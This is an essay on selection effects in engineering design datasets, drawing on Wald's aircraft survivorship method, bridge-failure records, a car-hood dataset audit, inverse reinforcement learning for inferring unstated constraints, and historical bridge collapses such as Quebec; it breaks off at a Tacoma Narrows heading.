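# Selection effects in design datasets and the unrecorded tests behind them

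## What a design dataset records and what it leaves out

A design dataset is a collection of descriptions of designed things, such as the outlines of aircraft wings, the dimensions of bridges, the structures of drug molecules, or the surfaces of car parts. Engineers have long used such collections to look up precedents. Researchers now also train machine-learning models on them, either to predict how a new design will perform or to generate new designs. Most of the real designs in these collections passed tests, received an authority's approval, found customers, and did not break badly enough to be withdrawn. The collections seldom describe this history, and they usually leave out designs that failed at one of these stages. Statisticians call it a selection effect when an example's inclusion in a collection depends on the quality one hopes to learn about from that collection.

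*DATED* (Picard, Schiffmann and Ahmed, 2023), a set of guidelines for building engineering datasets, notes that real designs are often deliberately of good quality. They cluster in a few areas of the design space, and many share attributes with the earlier versions that engineers refined to make them. Real designs are also scarce. One public collection of user-uploaded bicycle designs holds about 4,500, and companies keep their larger collections private.

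### Terms

Suppose a furniture maker keeps a spreadsheet of every chair model it has sold in forty years. Each row gives the seat height, leg thickness, back angle and weight. This stored description is the *design representation*. Picard and colleagues write it as a list of d numbers, x = [x₁, x₂, …, x_d], and call each number a feature. They call anything that can be derived from the list a label, such as a performance figure or whether the design meets a constraint. Their example is a public table of about 1,600 real airfoils (wing cross-sections). Each row has 384 features, the coordinates of 192 points on the surface, and one label, the ratio of lift to drag. The coordinates fully specify the shape, but they don't include the wing's material or the cost of making it.

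The chairs on the spreadsheet passed a load test, met the fire rules for upholstery, satisfied shop buyers and survived years of people tipping them back on two legs. The *survival filter* is everything that removed designs before they could enter the dataset: tests, regulation, rejection by the market and failure in use.

A *learned prior* is a model of which designs are likely, fitted to the recorded ones and used to generate or judge new ones. If it were fitted to the chairs, it would give a high probability to legs 35 mm thick and a very low one to legs 12 mm thick, reproducing the rarity of thin legs in the dataset. Much of the dispute is about whether such a model also contains any information about thin legs snapping.

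If the maker also wrote down the load at which each chair broke, a model could learn to predict that load from the dimensions. Such a model is a *surrogate*, which predicts a design's score and replaces the real test during a search. An *optimiser* is any procedure that searches for designs scoring high on a stated objective, such as the lightest chair with a predicted breaking load above 150 kg. It can try thousands of chairs in the time a workshop needs to glue one. But the objective doesn't keep the search near the old chairs, so it may well end up *off the data*, in a region where the dataset has few or no examples. Picard and colleagues note that models usually do worse there.

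### Three kinds of omission

The spreadsheet can be incomplete in three ways, and they do different damage.

A design dataset may leave out the designs that failed. Suppose a chair maker load-tests 300 prototypes and records only the 90 that hold. Anyone who still has the test procedure can run it on a new chair, but a model trained on those records has no *failure data*, meaning recorded examples of designs that broke a constraint or failed a test (machine-learning papers also call them negative data). Without these examples, the model has no direct evidence of where the boundary between passing and failing designs lies.

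A design dataset may leave out a test that every design in it had to pass. For example, a spreadsheet of upholstered chairs may not mention that each one had to resist a lit cigarette. When every example satisfies a constraint, someone who has only the data can't tell that the constraint existed unless it left some trace in the recorded features.

A dataset may include rejected designs but omit the reasons for rejection. Suppose a chair maker keeps its rejected chairs in the dataset and labels them all "discontinued", although some broke, some cost too much, and some were an unpopular green. A model trained on that label learns a mix of strength, price and fashion, and cannot separate them.

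Datasets often have several of these omissions at once. An *unrecorded test* is one that designs had to pass, but whose existence, criterion or failed cases the dataset does not show. An *unrecorded property* is one that affected survival but is absent from the design representation. For example, the glue in the joints determines which chairs last, but the dataset has no column for it.

### What survivors reveal when the filter is known

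Data on survivors can support strong conclusions if we know how the survivors were selected. The standard example comes from the Second World War. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, used the damage on returning aircraft to estimate how likely a hit was to bring one down. He also needed to know how many planes had set out and where bullets land. In his hypothetical example, 400 planes leave and 359 return, 240 of them without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Let q be the chance of surviving a single hit, the same for every hit, and let a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on be the shares of the 400 that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. Only a fraction q of the planes that took one hit came back, so a₁/q is the share that took one hit, including lost planes. Similarly, a₂/q² is the share that took two.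 These shares must add up to the share of planes that were hit, so a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + a₄/q⁴ = 1 − a₀ = 0.4, which gives q = 0.85. The engines make up 26.9% of the surface in the example but carry only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes, because many planes with engine hits never returned. The chance of surviving an engine hit is therefore 0.193/0.269 × 0.85, or 0.61, so such a hit downs the plane with a probability of 0.39, against 0.05 for a hit on the fuselage. Without knowing where bullets land, the method cannot estimate the vulnerability of each area. If every hit on the survivors is in one area, then either bullets never strike the other areas or every strike there is fatal, and data on the survivors alone cannot show which is true. Wald proposed to get the distribution of hits from the dispersion of the guns, or by firing dummy bullets.

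Popular retellings of Abraham Wald's aircraft work add a good deal to what the sources record. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the only sources on this work are the memoranda and two short, vague mentions in a colleague's memoir. CNA, the research organisation that reprinted the memoranda, notes that analysts applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

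A design dataset seldom records how many designs there were before filtering or how they were distributed. Two engineering datasets illustrate this gap and how much labour it takes to recover even part of the missing information.

### Bridges in service and bridges that failed

The National Bridge Inventory, which the US Federal Highway Administration has published every year since 1992, covers all publicly owned bridges in the country that are at least 6.1 m long, with more than 100 fields for each bridge. No federal body keeps a matching record of failures. The New York State Department of Transportation started a national failure database in 1990, after a fatal collapse there. *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data* (Wirkijowski and Moon, 2020) describes how the department collects its data. Every four years it sends the other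 states a questionnaire asking for each failed bridge's location, year of construction, year of failure, material and type, cause of failure, and whether the collapse was total or partial. Answering is voluntary, and many states do not answer. Some have replied that they had nothing to add, even though other publications had already documented failures on their roads.

Wirkijowski and Moon tried to join the inventory, which lacks the failed designs, to the New York database, which lacks most of the design details. They searched the New York database for failures between 1992 and 2018 caused by flooding or scour (the washing away of the ground around a foundation) and found 439 in 30 states. The entries have no structure numbers, so they had to match the records by hand, comparing the road, river, year of construction and bridge type despite misspellings and blank fields. In the three states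 with enough cases, they could confidently match 125 of 217 failures. For one in ten of the matched bridges, the last inventory record was more than a decade older than the failure.

Even the number of failures is an estimate. Wirkijowski and Moon summarise part of an earlier statistical analysis of failure records that started from 25 years of data from a single state department. It estimated about one failure per 4,700 bridges a year, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 6,900 to one in 2,700, and checked that range against failures in six other departments. Extrapolated to the whole country, this gives an expected 128 failures a year, with a range of 87 to 222. These figures imply a stock of about 600,000 bridges. The analysis also found that no era of construction was more prone to failure than another, and that the failure rate did not drop significantly after changes to design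 specifications and maintenance rules.

That last finding is only weak evidence against the idea that newer bridges have passed a stricter filter. The top of the interval is about two and a half times the bottom, so the estimate is consistent with a moderate improvement, and the statistical model behind it requires a constant rate. Water also caused over half of the failures in the New York database, and a rule that makes a deck or girder stronger does little for a pier that has lost the ground beneath it.

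Besides the missing failures, the inventory lacks the type, geometry and depth of a bridge's foundations. Foundation depth is an especially clear case of an unrecorded property that matters for scour. The inventory does include inspectors' ratings of vulnerability to scour, but these predicted few of the failures. Of the 125 matched failures, inspectors had rated only 23 as scour critical, the category that calls for action. They had judged 31 stable, with any scour staying above the footing, and had never evaluated another 32. Wirkijowski and Moon read this as a very low correlation between rating and failure. That may be a little harsh, since the rating had some predictive value, though not much. Scour-critical bridges made up about 18% of the failures but only about 10% of the bridges over water in those states in 2018.

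A model trained on the joined records would pick up other differences between the failed bridges and the rest. For example, the failed bridges had narrower decks. Wirkijowski and Moon suggest that this might point to a mechanism, but deck width could also just correlate with age or the size of the road. In that case it is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that correlated with the wanted one among past designs. An optimiser that scored bridges with such a model could improve a bridge's score by widening the deck while leaving the foundation as shallow as before.

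### Car hoods that a computer could not finish

CarHoods10k, which researchers at Ohio State University and the Honda Research Institute released in 2022, is a synthetic dataset of software-generated designs for the ribbed inner panel of a car hood. The researchers combined ten hood surfaces with eleven patterns of pockets and varied each combination over 100 settings, which would make 11,000 designs, but the software built only 10,478. Finite element analysis, a numerical simulation of how a part deforms under load, then returned results for 10,070 of those.

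Chavare (2026), in *KPI-Conditioned Generative Design of Automotive Hood Inner Panels*, audited the released files before training models on them. He found 10,433 geometry files and 10,070 rows of results, but only 9,867 matched pairs of a shape and a result, so 566 shapes have no result and 203 results have no shape. The dataset omits failed rows instead of leaving them blank, so a user who pairs files with rows by position will assign stresses to the wrong hoods from the first gap onwards. Chavare paired them by identifier, then checked the pairing by calculating a hood's mass from its volume and the density of steel and comparing it with the listed mass. For the first hood he tried, both were 14.86 kg.

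Each of those gaps occurred because a program could not construct a shape or a simulation did not deliver a result. No hood was left out because it bent, cracked or hurt a pedestrian. A model that learned to avoid these failures would therefore have learned to avoid shapes the software has difficulty with. The gaps could still distort the data if they cluster at extreme settings, but they carry no information about what makes a hood fail on a car.

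The dataset never included the tests that real hoods face, so their absence leaves no visible gaps in the data. Chavare lists the factors that determine which rib pattern a factory chooses: how deep the press must draw the metal, where the hinges and latch go, which zones must yield on impact with a pedestrian's head, and which tools and parts the manufacturer wants to reuse. He writes that no available dataset includes any of these factors. Two patterns can have the same stress, deflection and mass even though only one suits the production line. Industry experts reviewed the CarHoods10k designs and found them realistic and manufacturable, which suggests that the shapes reflect some of these constraints. But the performance data consist of three numbers per hood, none of which measures realism or manufacturability.

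The dataset's makers simulated two loads, lifting the hood and twisting it, but deliberately left out the twisting results because the two sets of results correlated strongly. This is reasonable for a table of existing designs. But an optimiser using the dataset relies on that correlation to ensure that a new panel resists twisting. The correlation was found among 10,000 similar panels and is not guaranteed to hold for a panel unlike them.

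Even recorded designs can differ by less than the error of Chavare's own surrogate. It predicts peak stress with an average error of 7.34%, while hoods of the same family (one surface with one pocket pattern) differ in stress by 8.75% on average. In 57 of the 104 families he used, the error is larger than the differences between hoods. The surrogate is good at telling families apart but poor at ranking hoods within a family. Chavare also used it to score newly generated hoods, and he acknowledges that only new finite element analysis could confirm those scores. Analyzing about 20 designs from a single family would be enough.

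### The question and four answers to it

A model trained on designs that passed earlier tests will mostly produce designs that look like them. It may have learned what the tests screened for, so that it would also reject an unfamiliar design that would have failed them. Or it may have learned only the correlations that the tests left in the data, such as thick legs, wide decks, and a stiffness in lifting that came with stiffness in twisting. Both kinds of model give the right answer on designs close to the recorded ones, so they are hard to tell apart until an optimiser proposes something new.

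There are four main views on whether a model can learn the constraints and tests that a design dataset leaves out. Some people think the proportions of surviving designs reflect the constraints they had to meet, including those nobody wrote down, and that a good enough model can learn them. Others think the designs reflect only the habits of past practice, which protect new work as long as it resembles the old, and they cite the history of bridge collapses as support. A third group expects a model trained on building codes, manuals and accident reports to supply the tests that are missing from the designs. A fourth thinks that neither surviving designs nor texts are enough, and that engineers have to record failures and rerun the tests on whatever the optimiser proposes.

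## The view that surviving designs carry constraints nobody wrote down

People who give instructions tend to leave out whatever is already the way they want it. Someone who sends a household robot to the front door won't think to tell it not to break the vase in the hall, because the vase is already intact. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) argues that a robot can infer some of these unspoken preferences from the state of the house. The residents have been acting in the house for years, so its state already suits them. If the vase stands where they walk every day and is still intact, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

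The same reasoning is the best argument for learning hidden constraints from surviving designs. Chair makers have always had a reason to save wood, but the legs in the furniture maker's spreadsheet are 35 mm thick. Someone who holds this view would attribute the thickness to the load test, even though the spreadsheet has no column for breaking load. Biologists who train protein models on evolved sequences rely on a similar idea, because evolution has discarded most sequences that did not work.

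### Inferring wishes from the state of a room

The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the room for T steps before the robot arrived. It describes each state s of the room by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and assumes that the state is worth r(s) = θᵀf(s) to her. The weights θ are the unknowns. For any guess at θ, a standard model of imperfect choice gives the probability of each of her actions: she acts almost at random when her options are worth about the same, and nearly always takes the best one when the difference is large. A second model describes how actions change the room. Together they give the probability of any complete past, and adding up the pasts that end in the observed state s₀ gives the probability of that state:

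p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over every past that ends in s₀.

The algorithm then adjusts θ to make this probability as large as possible. For each possible past, it calculates the change in θ that would make that past more likely. It averages these changes, weighting each past by its probability given the observed room and the current θ. Once θ stops changing, the robot adds the inferred reward to the one in its instructions and plans with the sum.

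Suppose Alice has two equally short ways to the door, and one of them goes through a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a one in two chance of surviving a trip. If she cares a lot, it is almost certain to survive. After one trip, an intact vase only doubles the odds that she cares. After ten trips, an intact vase is strong evidence that she cares, because it would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving if she didn't. But a vase in a corner that no sensible route passes would survive either way, so its survival is no evidence of what she wants.

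Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds, where a robot moves from square to square, and compared it with three other policies. The first follows the instructions literally. The second is penalized for any change to the observed features. The third, relative reachability, is penalized for making states of the world harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

| Task | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from possible pasts |
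|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Same, with a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Same, but the instructions mention only the door | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
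| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train shows why it helps to know what people caused. The train moves along its track by itself, so a robot penalised for any change breaks it at once to keep it in place. The inference method gives the train's position no weight, because Alice's wishes don't help to explain it. In the apple task, the robot sees two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started, infers that she wants apples there, and picks more.

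The algorithm fails on the last task for the reason in the example above. Alice started in a known corner and would never have walked near the vase, so its survival carries no information, and the robot breaks it. The failure disappears when the algorithm isn't given her starting point and treats every square as equally likely, because some of her possible routes would then have gone through the vase. The same change also removes a false inference from the first task. When given the starting point, the algorithm infers that Alice slightly likes carpets, because her routes to the door usually cross them. That weight falls to nearly zero when she could have started anywhere. The algorithm can discard this correlation only by considering other ways the room could have reached the same state.

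Other spurious inferences remained. In the battery task, one of the two batteries was gone, and the algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The two explanations fit the state of the room almost equally well. This did no harm because the robot could only put batteries in the train, but a robot that could also throw them away might have discarded the remaining one.

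The results are more encouraging for prohibitions than for goals. When the algorithm overestimated how long Alice had been acting, it still learned what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is better evidence of care. But it became worse at inferring tasks, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much. A survival filter consists mostly of prohibitions, so this difference favours the view.

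Shah and colleagues also point out that some wishes are satisfied without anyone's effort. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer the wish. Engineering has similar cases. Concrete doesn't burn, so a dataset of concrete bridges contains no sign that engineers gave anything up for fire resistance. An optimiser that switched to another material could lose that resistance.

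### Cheap routes that nobody took

Constraint inference applies this reasoning when the goal is known but the prohibitions are not. If people want to cross a room quickly and they all walk around an empty-looking patch of floor, there is probably something on it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalize this by assuming that an agent takes a route ξ with probability proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is its reward, so short routes are common and long ones are rare. A constraint makes some routes impossible. If those routes would have total probability p without it, the probability of each remaining route rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p), and N observed routes that all respect the constraint become (1 − p)^−N times as likely.

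If 30% of people would cross the patch when nothing stopped them, then 20 people in a row are about 1,250 times as likely to walk around it with a constraint in place as without one. If only one person in a thousand would cross, the same 20 detours are just 2% more likely with a constraint. The detours are therefore evidence of a constraint only to the extent that it stopped people from doing something they would otherwise have done.

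Scobee and Sastry point out that this method can end up only memorising the demonstrations, because the constraint that makes them most likely is always the one that forbids everything they don't contain. To avoid this, they add one simple constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature, and stop when the next one barely improves the fit.

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, this procedure found real constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely have made that move anyway. Scobee and Sastry then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, although it marked only some of the obstacle's squares and put three constraints where there were none. It had an important advantage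 here, because the researchers had also recorded people crossing the same floor without the obstacle and learned from those walks how people choose their routes. A design dataset would similarly need a record of what engineers built before a regulation existed.

Real designers also want different things, and a method that assumes one goal could mistake a shared taste for a rule. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (the first author is a different Shah), infer several groups' preferences and their common constraints together. In their grid world, one group of experts likes grass, another likes rocks, and neither can enter water. Taste is a poor explanation when people with opposite tastes all avoid the same squares. Over 50 runs, the method found 95.5% of the forbidden squares on average, but about 13% of the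 squares it marked as forbidden were open. Some of these were ordinary ground that neither group had a reason to visit. Treating everyone as one group worked nearly as well (93.5% and 14%), so most of the success in this small test came from the basic method.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a second kind of evidence, which carries over to designs more directly. Suppose an expert maximises a reward r(x) subject to a hidden constraint c(x) ≤ 0. At the best allowed point, leaving out the terms for the system's motion, calculus requires that

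∇r(x) = λ∇c(x), with λ ≥ 0 and λc(x) = 0.

The left side is the direction in which the reward still increases. If it isn't zero, the expert stopped even though going further would have increased the reward, so a constraint must have prevented it. For chairs, if thinner legs would still save money and every maker stops at 35 mm, something must balance the saving. The condition λc(x) = 0 limits what we can infer, because when a design is comfortably inside a constraint, λ is zero and that constraint drops out of the equation.

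Their method also generates its own examples of failure. It learns from safe demonstrations how a robot moves, simulates small variations on the expert's behaviour, and keeps the ones that would have earned more reward. If the expert's behaviour was the best allowed, any variation that beats it must break the constraint, so the method treats the ones it keeps as probable violations. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71 (1 would be perfect), against 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received runs that might have broken the constraint. On five simulated walking robots, it reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE.

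These are good results, but the reasoning behind them is risky for design because it assumes that the expert had already found the best allowed option. Zhang and colleagues don't expect this to hold exactly and use it only as a rough guide, which worked in their simulations. Past chair makers were surely further from the best possible chair. If a model treats every chair that beats the catalogue as a probable failure, it will also reject the real improvements that people use optimisers to find.

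### A practice that embodies a test its users cannot state

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a case outside engineering in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava, a root that many people in the tropics eat, releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it would leave enough cyanide to cause goitre and nerve damage over many years.

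A cook who skipped the extra steps in the Amazonian method of preparing cassava would save a lot of work, and her family would seem fine. By the time anyone fell ill, she would have little reason to suspect the cooking. Henrich argues that no cook could discover from her own experience what the long procedure is for, but that copying all of it still protects her. The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian method, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

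Here a survival filter has acted on a practice, which now contains a test that nobody wrote down. Using Scobee and Sastry's reasoning, an observer who knew that the cooks value their time and that the short version tastes fine could infer from the extra days that something is wrong with the short version. But the observer would not learn that the problem is cyanide, or whether some quicker method would remove it just as well.

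The practice alone is also weak evidence that the steps in preparing cassava matter, because people keep many laborious customs that protect them from nothing. We know the steps matter because chemists can measure cyanide and because people elsewhere left them out and fell ill. Those illnesses are failure data. Someone with a dataset of finished cassava bread, and no record of how the cooks made it, would have much less evidence than someone who watched them work.

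### What these methods know about the past

All these methods have information that a design dataset usually lacks. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe it in general terms in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat the state of the world as a choice that people made, often without noticing, from a set of options. Shoes lined up at the entrance are informative because someone could have left them in a heap. To learn from the choice, a model needs information about what the other options were and how people choose among them.

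For designs, let m(x) be how often makers try a design x, and let s(x) be the chance that it survives. Designs then appear in the dataset in proportion to m(x)s(x). A learned prior fitted to the designs alone estimates this product and cannot separate its parts. Suppose chairs with thin legs make up 1% of a catalogue. If they were also 1% of the chairs makers tried, they survived as often as the rest. If they were 20% of the chairs tried, they survived only about a twenty-fifth as often. Wald could estimate the danger of an engine hit because he had a figure for m(x), based on how many planes set out and where bullets land. Scobee and Sastry get m(x) from a known goal, and Shah and colleagues get it from a model of how Alice acts. Some methods don't need to separate m(x) from s(x), because they only keep new designs near the old ones. These include quantilizers, which restrict an optimiser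 to the better part of a base distribution, and penalties for leaving such a distribution.

One objection is that people rarely have this knowledge. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) write in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that people generally can't describe an open-world environment perfectly, however much data and effort they put in, and that simulators are incomplete for the same reason. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the available options can lead to wrong conclusions about what people want. For example, chair legs might be 35 mm thick because sawmills sell wood in that size. If we assumed that makers could choose any thickness, we would wrongly infer that they chose 35 mm for strength.

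Later work on constraints has kept much of this requirement. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to systems with random outcomes, but they still calculate likelihoods from a given objective and dynamics (the rules by which actions change the system). *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes a known reward in its problem definition. Zhang and colleagues' main method also requires a known reward.

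Researchers have had more success replacing the known dynamics with learned ones. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the vase algorithm to simulated robots with too many possible pasts to add up. They trained one neural network to predict the previous action from the current state, and another to predict the state before that action. Applied repeatedly from the observed state, these networks produce plausible pasts. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of each past, using its current estimate of the reward, and adjusts that estimate until the forward runs resemble the reconstructed pasts.

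Their comparison with a simpler method comes close to a direct test of the question about survivors. The simpler method ignores history and rewards the robot for resembling the observed state, much as a learned prior favours designs that resemble the recorded ones. It did better than the full algorithm at making a simulated two-legged cheetah run backwards. From a single observed state, it scored 12,443, against 5,730 for the full algorithm and 13,361 for a robot trained on the true reward. At balancing a pendulum, however, the simpler method scored 6 out of 1,000 and the full algorithm 303. The simpler method also failed in several of the original grid worlds, and only the full algorithm came close to copying a cheetah balancing on its front leg. Resemblance seems to be enough when a single snapshot makes the goal clear, as a running cheetah does, but not when the goal depends on how the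 snapshot came about.

Even the full algorithm used a simulator, to run forwards and to correct errors in the learned models. Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train and could reconstruct at most about ten steps of the past in the balancing task. For the pendulum, random movements never produced examples of balancing, so they had to add runs from an expert that could already do it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated failures are only as good as the learned dynamics away from the demonstrations.

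Both methods learn dynamics from records of a state, an action, and the state that followed. A table of finished bridges or chairs has no such records. A manufacturer's revision history might supply them, if it showed each version of a part, what the engineers altered, and which versions they abandoned. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) can also seek out new demonstrations where the constraint is still uncertain, which the researchers tried on a real robot arm. An engineer with forty years of old chairs could do the same only by asking makers to design new ones.

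## The view that surviving designs carry only the habits of past practice

No seat in the furniture maker's catalogue sags noticeably, although nobody tested for it. A chair seat is about 45 cm wide, and a board that won't snap over that distance is usually stiff enough to stay flat. Suppose someone uses the same board for a bench four times as wide, with the same load per centimetre. The bending moment, which determines whether the board breaks, grows with the square of the width, so it becomes 16 times as large. A board much stronger than the chair required might survive that. But the sag grows with the fourth power of the width and becomes 256 times as large, so a sag of 0.1 mm in the chair becomes 2.6 cm in the bench.

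People who take the second view think that surviving designs have many properties like this flatness by luck or as a by-product of some other requirement. New designs keep these properties only while they resemble the old ones. A model fitted to the catalogue would produce flat seats as long as it produced chairs, but it would have no information about sagging, because no recorded chair came near the width at which sagging matters. The main evidence comes from bridges, where engineers have repeatedly stretched a form that worked, much as an optimiser would, and official inquiries recorded in detail what went wrong.

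### Five collapses and one explanation

Paul Sibly studied such cases for a doctoral thesis at the University of London. He and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, published the findings as *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977). According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* (2013), they examined 143 accidents and identified a series in which a well-established type of bridge had a weakness that eventually made one collapse.

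| Collapse | Accepted form | Effect that became decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | The girders twisted and buckled sideways |
| Tay, 1879 | Truss | Wind pressure, for which the design allowed far too little |
| Quebec, 1907 | Cantilever | Members in compression buckled |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension bridge | The deck moved in the wind |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girder | Plates buckled because of small errors of shape and stresses left by welding |

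In Sibly and Walker's explanation of the series, the design method leaves out some factor because it matters little for strength or stability in the early examples of a form. As engineers build larger versions, the factor becomes more important until it determines whether the bridge stands. The designer of the bridge that falls has provided all the strength the accepted method requires, but the bridge behaves in a way the method doesn't cover. By then the profession has forgotten what the method was based on, and therefore where it stops being valid.

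The Dee Bridge is an early case of an inspector trusting a design because similar bridges had survived. Foundries rarely cast beams longer than about 30 feet, so engineers joined beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties for safety. Robert Stephenson's bridge over the Dee used this design to span almost 100 feet. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, recounts the case in American Scientist (2004). The government inspector who passed the bridge in 1846 disliked this kind of trussing, but he more or less conceded that the many such bridges already standing had persuaded him. The bridge fell the next year, just after workers had spread gravel on the deck. Brady explains that the ties, which engineers had counted as a reserve, squeezed and bent the girders.

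Some of the other cases are much weaker evidence for the explanation than Quebec and Tacoma Narrows. Petroski notes in American Scientist that none of the Tay Bridge's individual spans was longer than engineers had already built. Its designer assumed a maximum wind force that may have been barely a fifth of the force on the night it fell. Researchers who later enlarged photographs of the wreck found many broken lugs, a sign of metal fatigue in a loosely built structure. This looks more like poor work than a proven form taken too far. The box girder was not an old form in 1970 either; Firth, in *Learning from history*, describes it as a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s.

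### The Quebec Bridge

A cantilever bridge has two arms that reach over the water from the main piers, with a shorter span hanging between their tips. An anchor arm on the landward side balances each one. The lower chords, the long members along the bottom of the arms, are in compression. The first plan for the Quebec Bridge had a main span of 1,600 feet. Griggs writes in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* that Theodore Cooper, the bridge company's consulting engineer, recommended 1,800 feet to save time and money on the piers. That made it the longest cantilever span in the world, ahead of the Forth Bridge in Scotland at 1,710 feet.

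Cooper also changed the specification. Griggs writes that Cooper cut the wind load from 56 pounds per square foot, which engineers had adopted after the Tay disaster, to 30. He raised the permitted stress in the steel to 21,000 pounds per square inch in ordinary use and 24,000 in extreme conditions, when 16,000 was usual. The smaller wind load removed a margin that engineers had added after an earlier failure, but it did not cause the collapse on 29 August 1907. The wind that day was so light that the government's investigators left it out of their stress calculations. They also give the original wind load as 25 pounds, not 56, and considered it enough for the site.

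The bridge's own weight mattered more. An engineer has to guess a bridge's weight before designing it, because its members must carry that weight, and then correct the guess as the drawings progress. Peter Szlapka, the contractor's designing engineer, kept the same guess when the span went from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. If a builder enlarges every dimension of a structure by a factor of k, its weight grows by a factor of k³ but the cross-sections that carry it grow only by k², so the stress from its own weight grows by k. Here k is 1.125, so that stress rises by 12.5%. Galileo described the same problem centuries earlier, in a book that opens with stories of ships and obelisks that broke up after builders had scaled them up from smaller ones that held, as Petroski recounts in the magazine of the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC).

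Part of the bridge was already standing when Szlapka noticed the error. Cooper estimated the extra stress at 7% and let the work go on. According to the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), the error alone was serious enough to condemn the bridge. The specification required designers to use the true weight, but engineers seldom insisted on such clauses because they could estimate the weight of an ordinary span very closely from experience. The commissioners saw no excuse for following that habit on a structure so far outside experience.

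The extra weight hastened the collapse, but the commissioners attributed the collapse itself to the design of the lower chords. Each chord consisted of four tall ribs of riveted plates standing side by side, with a lattice of light bars joining them. A slender column buckles at a load of

P = π²EI/l²,

where E is the stiffness of the material, l is the column's length, and I measures how far the material lies from the axis about which the column bends. Two plates one inch thick with their centres ten inches apart have an I about 300 times as large when something ties them rigidly together as when each bends alone. Thick columns like those at Quebec gain less, because the steel crushes first, but they too depend on their lattice to make the ribs act as one. The lattice has little to do while the chord is straight. Once the chord bends slightly, the force on the lattice grows in proportion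 to the compression in the chord.

Engineers had no accepted theory of how strong a lattice had to be. The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908), an appendix to the inquiry, observes that engineers had used latticed columns successfully for 25 years and designed the details entirely by practical rules. At Quebec, a chord with 781 square inches of steel had the same latticing as one with 301. For its size, the Quebec chord the commission examined had less sideways stiffness, less lattice and fewer rivets than that of any earlier great cantilever bridge. The designers complied with the specification's clauses on latticing, but there were only a few, all copied from small bridges.

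In August 1907, an inspector found one rib of a lower chord three-quarters of an inch out of line. A little over a week later, it was two and a quarter inches out. Some of the contractor's men believed the bend had been there from the start. The bridge fell before anyone stopped the work, and 75 men died.

Compression members in earlier bridges worked at low stress, a safeguard that no rule required. Engineers had come to load steel as heavily in compression as in tension, although the previous generation had known that columns fail sooner. The practice had always succeeded, but the commissioners suspected this was only because ordinary bridges rarely stressed the steel much beyond half its elastic limit, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. Cooper's specification used up that margin. His extreme stress of 24,000 pounds per square inch rises to about 26,000 with the missing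 weight, which the commissioners put at nearly 10%. They thought the elastic limit of the plates might be not much above 27,000.

One surviving bridge, the Forth Bridge, did give designers reason for caution. It was the only earlier structure of similar size, and its main compression members were practically solid, with no lattice. The Royal Commission regretted that American engineers had not studied it more closely. This counts somewhat in favour of the first view, that surviving designs carry constraints. But a single example could not show whether a bridge of that size needed solid members or whether British builders preferred them. The designers could have answered the question by loading trial columns in a testing machine, which they had access to but did not use for this purpose.

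### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

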